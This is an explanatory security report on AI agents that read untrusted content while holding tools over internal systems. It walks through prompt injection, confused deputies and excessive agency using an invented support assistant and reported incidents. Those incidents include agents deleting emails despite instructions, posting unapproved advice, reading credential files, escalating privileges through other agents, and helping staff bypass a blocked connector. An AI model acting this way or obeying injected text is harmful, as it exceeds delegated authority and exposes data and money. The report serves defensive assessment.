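# AI assistants that read untrusted content and can act on internal systems

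## What the pattern is and why it is dangerous

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which takes in text and predicts the text that should follow. Many organisations introduce assistants to summarise documents, answer questions or draft correspondence. Some assistants also have login credentials and *tools*, which are functions that let the program read a record, send an email or run a command. An assistant whose model chooses and calls tools in a loop is an *agent*. When an agent reads messages from outsiders and can also change internal systems, the outsiders may gain a way into those systems, because the words in a message can influence which tools the model calls.

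The *case helper*, an invented example, is an AI assistant that a company introduces for the 40 staff of its support department. Its *declared remit*, the job its owner wrote down, is to summarise support cases and draft replies. It reads 1,000 customer emails a day. It has six tools and runs on one *service account*, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. That account can open 200,000 customer records.

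| Tool | What a call does |
|---|---|
| Read case | Returns the emails and staff notes in a support case |
| Read customer record | Returns the stored details of any of the 200,000 customers |
| Search documents | Searches the company's internal documents |
| Fetch web page | Retrieves the page at a given web address |
| Send email | Sends a message from the support department's address |
| Issue refund | Pays money back to a customer |

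The agent's job is to summarise and draft, so it doesn't need the tools for sending replies and paying refunds, which staff could do themselves. Its *effective authority*, meaning everything it can read, change or send, is much wider than its job requires.

Suppose a customer sends an ordinary complaint and adds a paragraph telling the assistant to pay a refund. When a staff member asks for a summary of the case, the assistant opens it, and the customer's paragraph enters the model's input alongside the staff member's request. The model may respond by calling the refund tool. The program runs that call on the service account, and the payment system accepts the login as valid and pays the refund. A different paragraph could lead the assistant to open another customer's record and email the contents to an outside address. The customer needs no password for any internal system, and the staff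 member, who asked only for a summary, may still receive a good one.

### Three conditions, and what "ungoverned" adds

An agent fits the pattern when three conditions hold together:

- **Authority over internal systems.** The agent can bring about an *effect*: a change to a system, or a disclosure of data.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** The agent reads text or images that someone without authority over the task could have written. Customers' emails qualify, and so does a note from a colleague who may not approve refunds.
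- **No independent check between the two.** No fixed rule and no person outside the model decides whether the action goes ahead.

An *open path* is a route from untrusted content to an effect without such a check. The case helper has one that ends in a refund and another that ends in a leaked record. If the company removed all six tools and pasted emails into the assistant by hand, a hostile email could still produce a misleading summary that staff might act on, but the assistant could not pay anyone. Requiring a person to approve each refund would close the refund path but not the record path. A line in the assistant's prompt that forbids refunds does not count as an independent check, because the same model that reads the customer's email has to apply it.

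An agent is *ungoverned* when it has no accountable owner, no record of its authority and no enforced limit. This is a separate problem from having an open path. A company can know about an open path, assign someone to it and temporarily accept the risk, while another company can have an agent that nobody looks after but that has no open path. The case helper would be ungoverned in every respect if the employee who set it up had moved to another team, no list showed that its account can open 200,000 records, and the refund tool accepted any amount.

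Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 primary sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and set a similar standard. People should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found that few documented deployments do all of this reliably from end to end. They relied on published descriptions, so their finding doesn't show how often agents that companies run without describing them meet the standard.

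### From prompt to tool call to effect

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, presents tool use as a contract between the model and the application around it. The application defines the available operations, the model determines when to call them, and the application (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) does the running. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives much the same sequence for its own models and includes refunds for lost orders among its examples of what a tool might do. For the case helper the sequence goes like this:

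1. A member of staff asks for a summary of a case. The program sends the model this request, the company's standing instructions and a description of each of the six tools.
2. The model returns a structured request that contains the name of a tool, here "read case", and the values to use with it, here the case number.
3. The program runs the tool with the service account's credentials.
4. The program adds the result, which includes the customer's email, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
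5. The model writes the summary or requests another tool. If it requests another tool, the program runs that one too, and the loop continues.

The customer's words enter the conversation when the program returns the result of "read case". Any refund happens when the program runs the model's next request. The basic loop does not check whether the staff member, the company or the customer wanted that request, so a developer who needs to know must add a separate check.

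Read access matters as well as write access. Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation broadly enough to include low-risk reads, since a read also exercises someone's authority. In the case helper, reads bring customers' text into the conversation, along with private records that a later call could send out. Tools also make prompt manipulation more dangerous because, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), they allow it to cause incorrect actions rather than just incorrect text.

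### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The program hands the model its input as one sequence of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in which a model processes text. This sequence contains the standing instructions, the staff member's request, the tool descriptions and the customer's email. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), the model passes every token through the same attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to the others) and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. This makes *indirect prompt injection* possible, in which someone places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* described the problem as early as February 2023.

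Developers do put labels around system instructions, user messages and tool results, and they train models to give some labels priority over others. These measures help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal activity and found one reason, which is that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from the label around it.

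Earlier measurements were consistent with this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports tests on nine models that were then state of the art, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Better prompts, automatic prompt optimisation and further training all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed highly useful. Those models are now old, and it remains a question whether better training could close the gap altogether.

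Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone cannot. They ask what a real separation would require and arrive at three properties:

- The system determines the origin of each input by something that the content of the input cannot forge.
- The system can verify that origin before it acts.
- No input that the system classes as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

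They then consider an agent that receives trusted and untrusted text in a single token stream and decides which is which from the tokens and the model's own computation. They claim that for any such agent, there is some text an attacker could write that the model would, with nonzero probability, treat as a trusted instruction. They reason that an attacker can try to reproduce whatever features the model has learned to associate with genuine instructions, and that the role labels are themselves only tokens.

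A probability above zero can still be very small, and Bhattarai and Vu state that they do not expect every deployment to be compromised or every trained defence to be useless. Models have become much harder to mislead. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", noted in August that none of 720 attempts had succeeded in a test that Anthropic commissioned, though he also wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). Such a result lowers the estimated risk for the attacks in the test, but it does not provide the guarantee that a company would want before giving an assistant access to both strangers' emails and a refund tool in the same conversation.

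### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Many security teams approach prompt injection through an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, for example, a field on a web page, and the database runs it as a command. The two attacks are similar, and Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying problem in both.

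In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, acknowledges that the two look alike at first. He imagines a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate's data is then treated as an instruction, as it would be in a badly written database query.

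Prompt injection lacks the fix that works for SQL injection. A database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Programmers can therefore use *parameterised queries*, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the engine never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because underneath it only predicts the next token. In David C's view, detecting injections, training models to prefer real instructions and marking passages as data all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

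The comparison is dangerous in practice because a team that thinks in terms of SQL injection will expect one correct fix, install a product that claims to provide it and close the ticket. David C asks organisations to accept that some risk will remain, to reduce its likelihood and impact, and to consider whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. To judge the impact, he suggests assuming the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. In the case helper's example, such an attacker could open 200,000 records, pay refunds and write to anyone from the support department's address.

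Bhattarai and Vu point out that engineers dealt with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting through architecture, and they want the same for agents. They would put the boundary outside the model, at the point where a program decides whether to run a tool call. This is largely compatible with the view of David C, who denies that anyone can rely on a boundary inside the model and also recommends deterministic safeguards at that point. On either account, the company cannot be sure how the model will read an email, but it can control which actions the model's response can trigger.

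### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting a term from the computer scientist Norm Hardy. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX, and users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made it collect statistics about how people used the programming language. It wrote these to another file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The billing file was in SYSX too. One user learned its name and supplied it as the destination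 for the debugging output. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system let it write over the billing file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

No one had broken through any protection. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and Hardy dates the fault to when somebody else added the licence. He could not find a sensible check to add to the compiler. Banning the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people with legitimate business there. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority for them.

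Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write debugging output there.

The case helper also acts with authority from two sources, the member of staff who wants one case summarised and the service account that can open every customer's record and pay refunds. *DelegateGuard* (2026) explicitly makes the connection to Hardy and notes that an attacker now reaches the deputy through the content that the user asked it to read. Surapani and colleagues identify three ways the agent's case differs from Hardy's.

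One difference is that the model's decision is probabilistic. Tymshare's compiler would have done the same thing each time it was given the same file name, so an engineer could reproduce the fault and confirm the repair. A model may ignore a planted instruction one day and follow the same instruction the next. If the model follows one planted instruction in 200 (a rate invented for illustration) and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 200 such emails has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/200)^200, or about 63%, of at least one success. Spread over a month, those 200 emails would be among roughly 30,000 that the case helper reads. A team that tested the attack ten times would most likely see it fail every time.

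The hostile request also arrives in the material the assistant reads. Tymshare's user started the compiler and typed a name where a file name was expected, so the engineers had a specific input to examine. The customer who writes to the support department never uses the case helper. A staff member starts the task for an honest purpose, and any sentence in the material can be the hostile request. The language model adds a confusion that Hardy's compiler did not have. The compiler correctly treated the file name as a file name but applied the wrong authority to it. The case helper can mistake a customer's sentence for an instruction and carry it out with the company's authority.

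Finally, the authority is spread across the member of staff, the company that configured the agent, the program that holds the credentials and the services that receive the calls. The payment system can authenticate the service account, but an ordinary login doesn't include any information about the email that prompted the call.

Hardy's remedy only partly applies here. Narrow permissions would keep the case helper away from records and tools that a task does not need. But *DelegateGuard* proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of the data passing through it cannot prevent leaks into a channel that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. If the case helper is allowed to email a customer, checking that permission will not stop it from including another customer's address in the email.

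### Data theft and harmful changes

The best-known short description of the danger is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison set out in June 2025. An attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The case helper meets all three conditions because it has access to customer records, reads customers' emails, and has tools for sending email and fetching web pages. Fetching a web page counts as external communication because the requested address can contain stolen data.

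Willison pointed to many real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. GitHub's server could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could leak private material. This case combines outside influence with excess authority, since an agent does not ordinarily need access to private repositories to handle a public issue. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data leaked.

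Stopping the agent from sending data out is a good way to prevent data theft, but it would not prevent the refund in the case helper example. The customer gains money without learning anything private, and the agent doesn't need to message anyone outside. In *Prompt injection* (November 2025), Willison acknowledged that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration" and leaves out other, nastier consequences of giving agents tools. He was discussing Meta's Rule of Two, a design rule that also counts the ability to change a system's state. He added that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change something can do harm even without access to sensitive data.

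| What a hostile email brings about in the case helper | Needs private data | Needs an outward channel | Within the trifecta | An open path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails one customer's record to a stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent sends a false notice from the support address | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent pays a refund that nobody owes | No | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison welcomed in June 2026, limits the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI says injected text can still reach ChatGPT and affect its responses. If a company took the same approach with the case helper and removed its email and web tools, it would block the most direct ways to send its 200,000 records to an attacker. The model would still read the customer's paragraph and could still call the refund tool.

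## Why an assistant built to advise ends up able to act

An assistant built to summarise cases can gain the ability to pay refunds through separate choices about logins, permissions and tools, each of which looks harmless to the person making it. A company rarely makes that change in a single decision. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, calls the result *excessive agency*. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. The definition covers a model's own errors as well as planted instructions.

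OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes:

- **Excess functionality.** The agent has tools, or functions within tools, that its job does not require.
- **Excess permissions.** The login behind a tool has wider rights in the receiving system than the job requires.
- **Excess autonomy.** The application carries out high-impact actions without independent confirmation.

OWASP describes a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The developer picks a mail plugin that can also send messages, and a hostile email leads the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, by using a login with read-only rights, or by requiring the user to press "send" on every message. For any harmful action, an assessor can therefore ask whether the agent has a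 tool for it, whether the login permits it, and whether anything outside the model would stop it.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For this edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, called excessive agency the risk on which the experts and the incident record agree most clearly. Prompt injection kept first place, although incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but cannot be confirmed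 from the incident count. Concern about excessive agency depends less on such an explanation, because an assistant with more authority than it needs can do damage without any attacker.

### Whose rights the agent uses

Every tool call reaches the receiving system under some login. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe two ways an agent can get one: a user delegates rights to it, or the organisation issues it its own identity.

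Delegation often lets an agent do everything its user may do, including things unrelated to the request, so the same assistant is more dangerous when an administrator uses it than when a trainee does. It may also reach parts of a user's life that the user never thought of connecting. In *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, Ma (2026) reports that a Meta employee said Muse, the company's AI agent, reminded her on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from a program that can read what the recipient can read. If her account is right, the agent had too much authority, and there is no sign that an outsider influenced it.

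The case helper uses its own service account, which has to work for all 40 staff. A trainee who may open only the cases on their own list can therefore ask the assistant about any of the 200,000 customers, and the records system will return the record because it accepts the service account. OWASP lists this as a case of excessive permissions, because a tool that is supposed to serve one user at a time is using a privileged general login.

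Some connectors accidentally give users a shared identity. Many agents get their tools from *MCP servers*, programs that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier research that found these servers commonly reuse stored authorisation regardless of who is calling. A trainee's request could then run with rights that a manager obtained an hour earlier.

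Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority as the set of pairs, each consisting of an operation and a resource, that an agent can cause its deployment to perform at a given time, either directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Reading one customer's record is one pair, and the case helper has 200,000 pairs for reading customer records alone. A case about one customer requires one of them, so the other 199,999 are surplus, not counting any pairs for emails or refunds.

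Systems granted excess permissions long before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories), which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Excess permissions persist because the people who hold them never use most of them. That disuse is less reassuring when an agent reads strangers' emails, because a stranger may find a use for permissions that no member of staff ever noticed.

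An assessor can find out whose login the agent uses by having it perform one harmless action and checking the receiving system's log. If the log shows the service account regardless of who made the request, a staff member with narrow access rights should ask the assistant for a record they cannot open themselves. If the log shows the user's own name, the assessor needs a list of the assistant's most privileged users, because an attacker who reaches the agent during one of their sessions may gain their access rights.

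### Permissions that come in bundles

Even a careful owner may find that no available permission fits the job. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub. A classic access token with the broad "repo" scope gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and all of them work in any repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

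GitHub also offers a narrower kind of token, which Parkinson and colleagues point out would have prevented the reported theft of private code through a public issue. But the user may next need to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the narrower token wouldn't allow that. A user who expects such interruptions has a reason to choose the broad token at the start.

The limitation also affects an *OAuth grant*, a user's consent for one application to act on their account in another using a token. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that the scopes in such a grant specify a kind of operation but not its values. A scope can allow an agent to make transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. A proposed extension, Rich Authorization Requests, would let a scope include such values. But each call would then need its own scope, which is effectively asking the user to confirm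 every step, and some amounts become known only while the task is running. Similarly, a permission for the case helper to "issue refunds" would not specify the customer or the amount.

Connectors also bundle permissions. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that has authenticated to an MCP server can access every tool on it, with no separate credential check for each. Even a well-configured server can therefore give an agent far more authority than anyone meant to grant.

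The assessor's task is to compare the wording of each grant with the assistant's declared remit and mark every right the remit does not explain. It also helps to ask whether the service offered a narrower permission and, if so, why nobody chose it. A company that chose a broad permission for convenience can switch to the narrower one the same day. If the supplier offers nothing narrower, the company has to enforce the limit elsewhere, for example in the program that calls the service.

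### Tools that arrive one at a time

An assistant can keep its name and its written description while its tools change. Suppose that the case helper acquired its six tools in this order:

| Tool added | Reason | What a hostile email could newly bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Read case, search documents | Launch of the assistant | A misleading summary |
| Read customer record | Drafts should mention the customer's order | Another customer's details in a draft |
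| Fetch web page | Staff want it to check parcel-tracking pages | Customer details leaving in a web address |
| Send email | Staff are tired of copying drafts by hand | Records or false notices sent to anyone |
| Issue refund | An update to the support-desk connector includes it | A payment that nobody owes |

Most of these additions save the staff some work, and a reviewer might well approve any one of them on its own. The danger comes largely from combining them, as in the lethal trifecta. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent with several tools gains the combined capabilities of those tools.

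OWASP describes other ways an agent ends up with tools it doesn't need. A developer may try a plugin, replace it with a better one and leave the old one available to the agent. A developer may also choose an open-ended tool, such as one that runs any command or fetches any web address, where a narrower one would do. Cline, a coding assistant, had a triage bot that could run commands although its job was to sort incoming reports.

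Nobody at the company decided to add the refund tool in the table. The company had approved a connector that read cases, and the connector's supplier later added refunds. The case helper's program loads the connector's list of tools each time it starts, so it began offering the new tool to the model. This surplus function worked immediately because the service account's role in the support-desk software already included refunds, a surplus permission that had done no harm while the agent had no tool to use it.

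A new feature may instead require a further permission, so someone sees a request for consent. *MCP-38* describes how permissions accumulate as new features request additional scopes and nobody withdraws the old ones when a feature disappears. The person who sees the request may click "Always Allow" or "Allow Once" without reviewing what the click authorises, a habit that *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) calls *consent erosion*. The protocol's specification requires the application to obtain explicit consent before it invokes any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

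Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, so refusals rarely interrupted the agent's work. The approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, because many of the requests were probably reasonable.

An assessor should ask for the list of tools the assistant had when it was approved and the list it has today. Every difference should have a reason and a person who accepted it. For each connector, the assessor should also check whether the program accepts only a fixed list of tools or whatever the supplier currently publishes.

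### Agents that call other agents

An agent that can pass work to other agents may be able to do more than its own tools allow. ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets and internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can find and call one another. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security products for online business software, published research by Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, on how an attacker could exploit this.

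Agents can call each other only if the language model supports discovering other agents, the agents belong to the same team, and they are discoverable. ServiceNow's defaults enable all three settings. Agents that an organisation publishes to the same chat channel join one team automatically, often without the user realising.

Costello placed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that might read it.

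When the administrator ran the categorising agent on the ticket, the coordinating software brought in the record-management agent. That agent read a ticket that the ordinary user could not access and copied its contents into that user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send information out by email.

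The agents ran with the administrator's rights because, by default, they use the rights of whoever starts the interaction. The ordinary user had thus turned them into confused deputies. The case combines outside influence with excess authority, though the influence came from a low-privileged account in a researcher's test. The finding is not evidence that criminals have used the method.

All three of OWASP's root causes contributed. The categorising agent could use functions it did not need to sort tickets, the administrator's rights were wider than the task required, and the tools ran without supervision. AppOmni recommends that customers divide agents into teams with narrow tasks and require a user to review the actions of powerful tools. Putting the record-management agent on another team would have prevented the categorising agent from calling it, and running its tools in supervised mode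 would have given the administrator a chance to refuse the copying.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, but early in 2026 the feature was still on by default. The software did not malfunction, since ServiceNow had designed the agents to find each other and each step stayed within the administrator's rights. However, a customer who installs an agent to sort tickets may not have knowingly accepted this behaviour. Better documentation helps only customers who read it and then change their settings.

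Costello wants the feature to be off until a customer turns it on. Customers who want the automation would still face the risk, but someone would at least have chosen to turn it on. His employer, AppOmni, had a commercial interest in the subject, as it announced a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents that same month (AppOmni, 2025). However, ServiceNow confirmed the finding, so it does not depend on AppOmni's word.

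ServiceNow did quickly fix a different flaw that Costello's team reported, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder by knowing their email address. The contrast suggests that a supplier may promptly fix a broken access rule but leave customers to manage a design that lets the wrong person benefit even when the rules work. An assessor who asks only whether the supplier has fixed all known vulnerabilities could miss such a design. It is safer to list every agent the assistant can call, along with the agents' tools and the assistant's own, and note which tools run without supervision.

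### Limits that exist only in the prompt

An owner who notices that an assistant has a tool it doesn't need may add an instruction to the prompt instead of removing the tool. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look over her emails and recommend which to delete and which to archive, and told it to confirm before acting. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), it started deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it several times to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

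No outsider was involved in this case. It shows excess authority in the form of excess autonomy. OpenClaw could delete messages from the start, and the only safeguard was an instruction that the model itself had to follow. If Yue had connected it through a login that could read messages but not delete them, the mail service would have rejected its mistaken requests to delete them.

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse gave a stranger a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. Such a disclosure can't be undone, whereas a user who learns of a deleted email may be able to restore it.

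OWASP advises having the receiving systems, not the model, decide whether to allow an action. However, some agent frameworks run tool calls without approval unless the developer requires it. An assessor should mark every "never" and "ask first" in the prompt and look for the rule in the program or receiving system that enforces each one. If there is no such rule, the assessor should list the action as something the agent can do.

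### The forum reply at Meta

In March 2026 an agent's unapproved message contributed to a security incident inside Meta. The Information, which had seen internal communications and an incident report, first reported the incident. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that the answer was meant only for the engineer.

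The advice was wrong. According to Privacy Guides, the employee who had asked the question followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could access internal data about employees and users without authorisation. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the time as over two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest internal severity level.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* likewise reports no evidence that anyone exploited their access. Clayton's statement is about what people did with that access, so it does not contradict the report that employees had access they should not have had, which Meta considered serious enough for its second-highest rating.

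Clayton also said that the agent had taken no action apart from giving a response, that a human could have given the same bad advice, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. These points have some force, since the agent never opened the data itself. An employee told The Information that other security issues added to the severity, according to Privacy Guides. If one person can expose sensitive data by following a forum post, the system has a weakness regardless of who wrote the post. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a human who trusted its output.

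The agent's task was to analyse a question for one engineer, which did not require posting on the forum. The comparison with a human adviser does not explain why it was able to post there. As The Verge observes, a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. If the agent had been required to show its answer to the engineer first, the engineer could have done that testing. The engineer might still have passed on the mistake, so this rule would only have made the incident less likely.

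The published accounts of the Meta incident mention no attacker or planted instruction, so the incident shows excess authority without outside influence. It gives assessors a reason to count posts, comments and replies among an agent's effects, and to find out who sees each of them first. An agent with few privileges can cause considerable damage if people with more privileges act on what it publishes.

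### Ways round a restriction

Blocking a tool or connector reduces an agent's authority only if the staff who relied on it do not restore the access another way. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes a case that NordLayer, a security vendor, made public in November 2026. A company had restricted the official connection between an AI assistant and Confluence, which held the company's internal documentation. An employee asked the assistant whether creating an API token, a credential that lets a program log in, would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

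The restriction applied to the official connector, and the documentation system still accepted the other connection. The employee may only have wanted to finish a task. An assessor who reads the official connector's configuration would conclude that the assistant cannot open those pages, so it is worth checking the documentation system for tokens that staff have created and asking staff how they now do the work that the restriction interrupted. Staff sometimes connect an outside product to a work account, and a link of this kind played a part in the breach of the hosting company Vercel through the AI tool Context.ai.

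In NordLayer's other observation, a quality assurance engineer used a coding assistant to examine software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and credentials for other systems, including a human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an external AI service. When it worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs on the machine can read) and exposed more passwords.

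Both incidents involved excess authority but no attacker. A vendor reported them after its own monitoring product found them, and its account doesn't show how common such behaviour is. However, the assistant's response to the missing file resembles behaviour that researchers have measured under controlled conditions.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks for which a tool with lower privileges was enough. Most chose a more powerful tool at what the paper calls a non-trivial rate, and many moved rapidly to broader tools after a failed attempt. Parkinson and colleagues cite results from 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time.

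*FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark for the same problem, identifies three patterns in such choices. The model tends to choose a tool that requires fewer arguments, even when it has the values the narrower tool needs. When a request mentions several targets, it uses a tool that covers many resources, even when repeated calls to a narrow tool would work. And when the narrow tool lacks an optional feature, the model switches to a more powerful tool that has it.

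A company therefore cannot assume that surplus tools will go unused if no attacker appears. If an employee asks the case helper to deal with a complaint about a late parcel, the model may issue a refund when a draft apology would have been enough. The assessor can check for this tendency in the assistant's logs of ordinary work. For a sample of tasks, they can compare the tools the model called with the least powerful ones that would have sufficed, paying particular attention to what the model did after a call failed.

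## List what the agent can actually do

An assistant's logs show only the authority it has already used, so an assessor also has to list everything the agent could do. The work has five steps:

1. Write down the declared remit.
2. List the credentials, tools, permitted argument values, runtime, network destinations and shared stores that the agent starts with.
3. Follow each item to the data, systems and further credentials that it opens up.
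4. Follow those in turn, and repeat until nothing new appears.
5. Compare the result with the remit.

### The remit and the starting list

The remit should be specific enough for a stranger to check an action against it. "Helps the support team" is too vague because it would cover almost anything. A usable remit for the case helper is "summarises the case a member of staff has opened and drafts a reply to the customer in that case, for the member of staff to send". The owner should write the remit before looking at the assistant's settings, because otherwise they may just describe what the assistant can already do.

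The remit should also state the purpose of the work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security executives, describes an agent that processes invoices and tries to renew an expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody assigned the agent to renew subscriptions, and doing so commits the company to a contract.

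The starting list for the case helper looks like this:

| What to list | Question to answer | Case helper |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Which logins, tokens and keys can the agent's program use, and what does each allow? | One service account that can open 200,000 customer records and pay refunds |
| Tools | Which functions can the model call today? | Six |
| Permitted argument values | Which values will the program and the receiving system accept? | Any customer, any recipient, any web address, and any refund the payment system will pay |
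| Runtime | What can the agent read or run on the machine where it works? | Nothing beyond its six tools, none of which opens local files or runs commands |
| Network destinations | Where can the agent send a request or a message? | Any email or web address, possibly including pages inside the company's network |
| Shared stores | Which files, caches, queues or indexes does the agent share with other programs or people? | The support cases and the company's internal documents |

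The argument values a tool accepts often matter more than its name. A "send email" tool that accepts only the address of the customer in the open case can do much less than one that accepts any address. The assessor should look for such limits in the code that runs the tool or in the receiving system, because a limit in the tool's description informs the model but does not restrict the tool.

The runtime matters most for coding agents, which usually have a *shell*, a tool that runs commands on a computer. An agent with a shell can use any file, stored password or network connection that the computer makes available to it. OpenAI points out that isolation depends on the environment in which the program around the model runs, and that the program alone does not isolate the agent. *GitInject* (2026), which tested prompt injection against agents that work on code repositories, includes an inventory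 with two especially useful columns, which show whether the job leaves an access token in the agent's working directory and which commands the agent may run. Together, these settings determine whether a successful injection can reach a credential.

The name of a mode or setting is weak evidence of what an agent can't do. *AuthorityLens* (2026) instead measures authority by working out which participants in a system can cause each of 599 fixed outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. It applied this method to 13 configurations of three coding agents. One agent, OpenCode, has "Plan" and "Build" modes with different workflows and permissions, yet the two modes gave the same result on every outcome.

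*AuthorityLens* also distinguishes an added agent that shares existing authority from one that separates authority by reviewing another agent's actions. In Google's Gemini CLI, adding a model as a reviewer left the system's total authority unchanged. The assessor should therefore still list everything the reviewed agent can do, particularly since text that misleads one model may also mislead the other.

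### Following each item until nothing new appears

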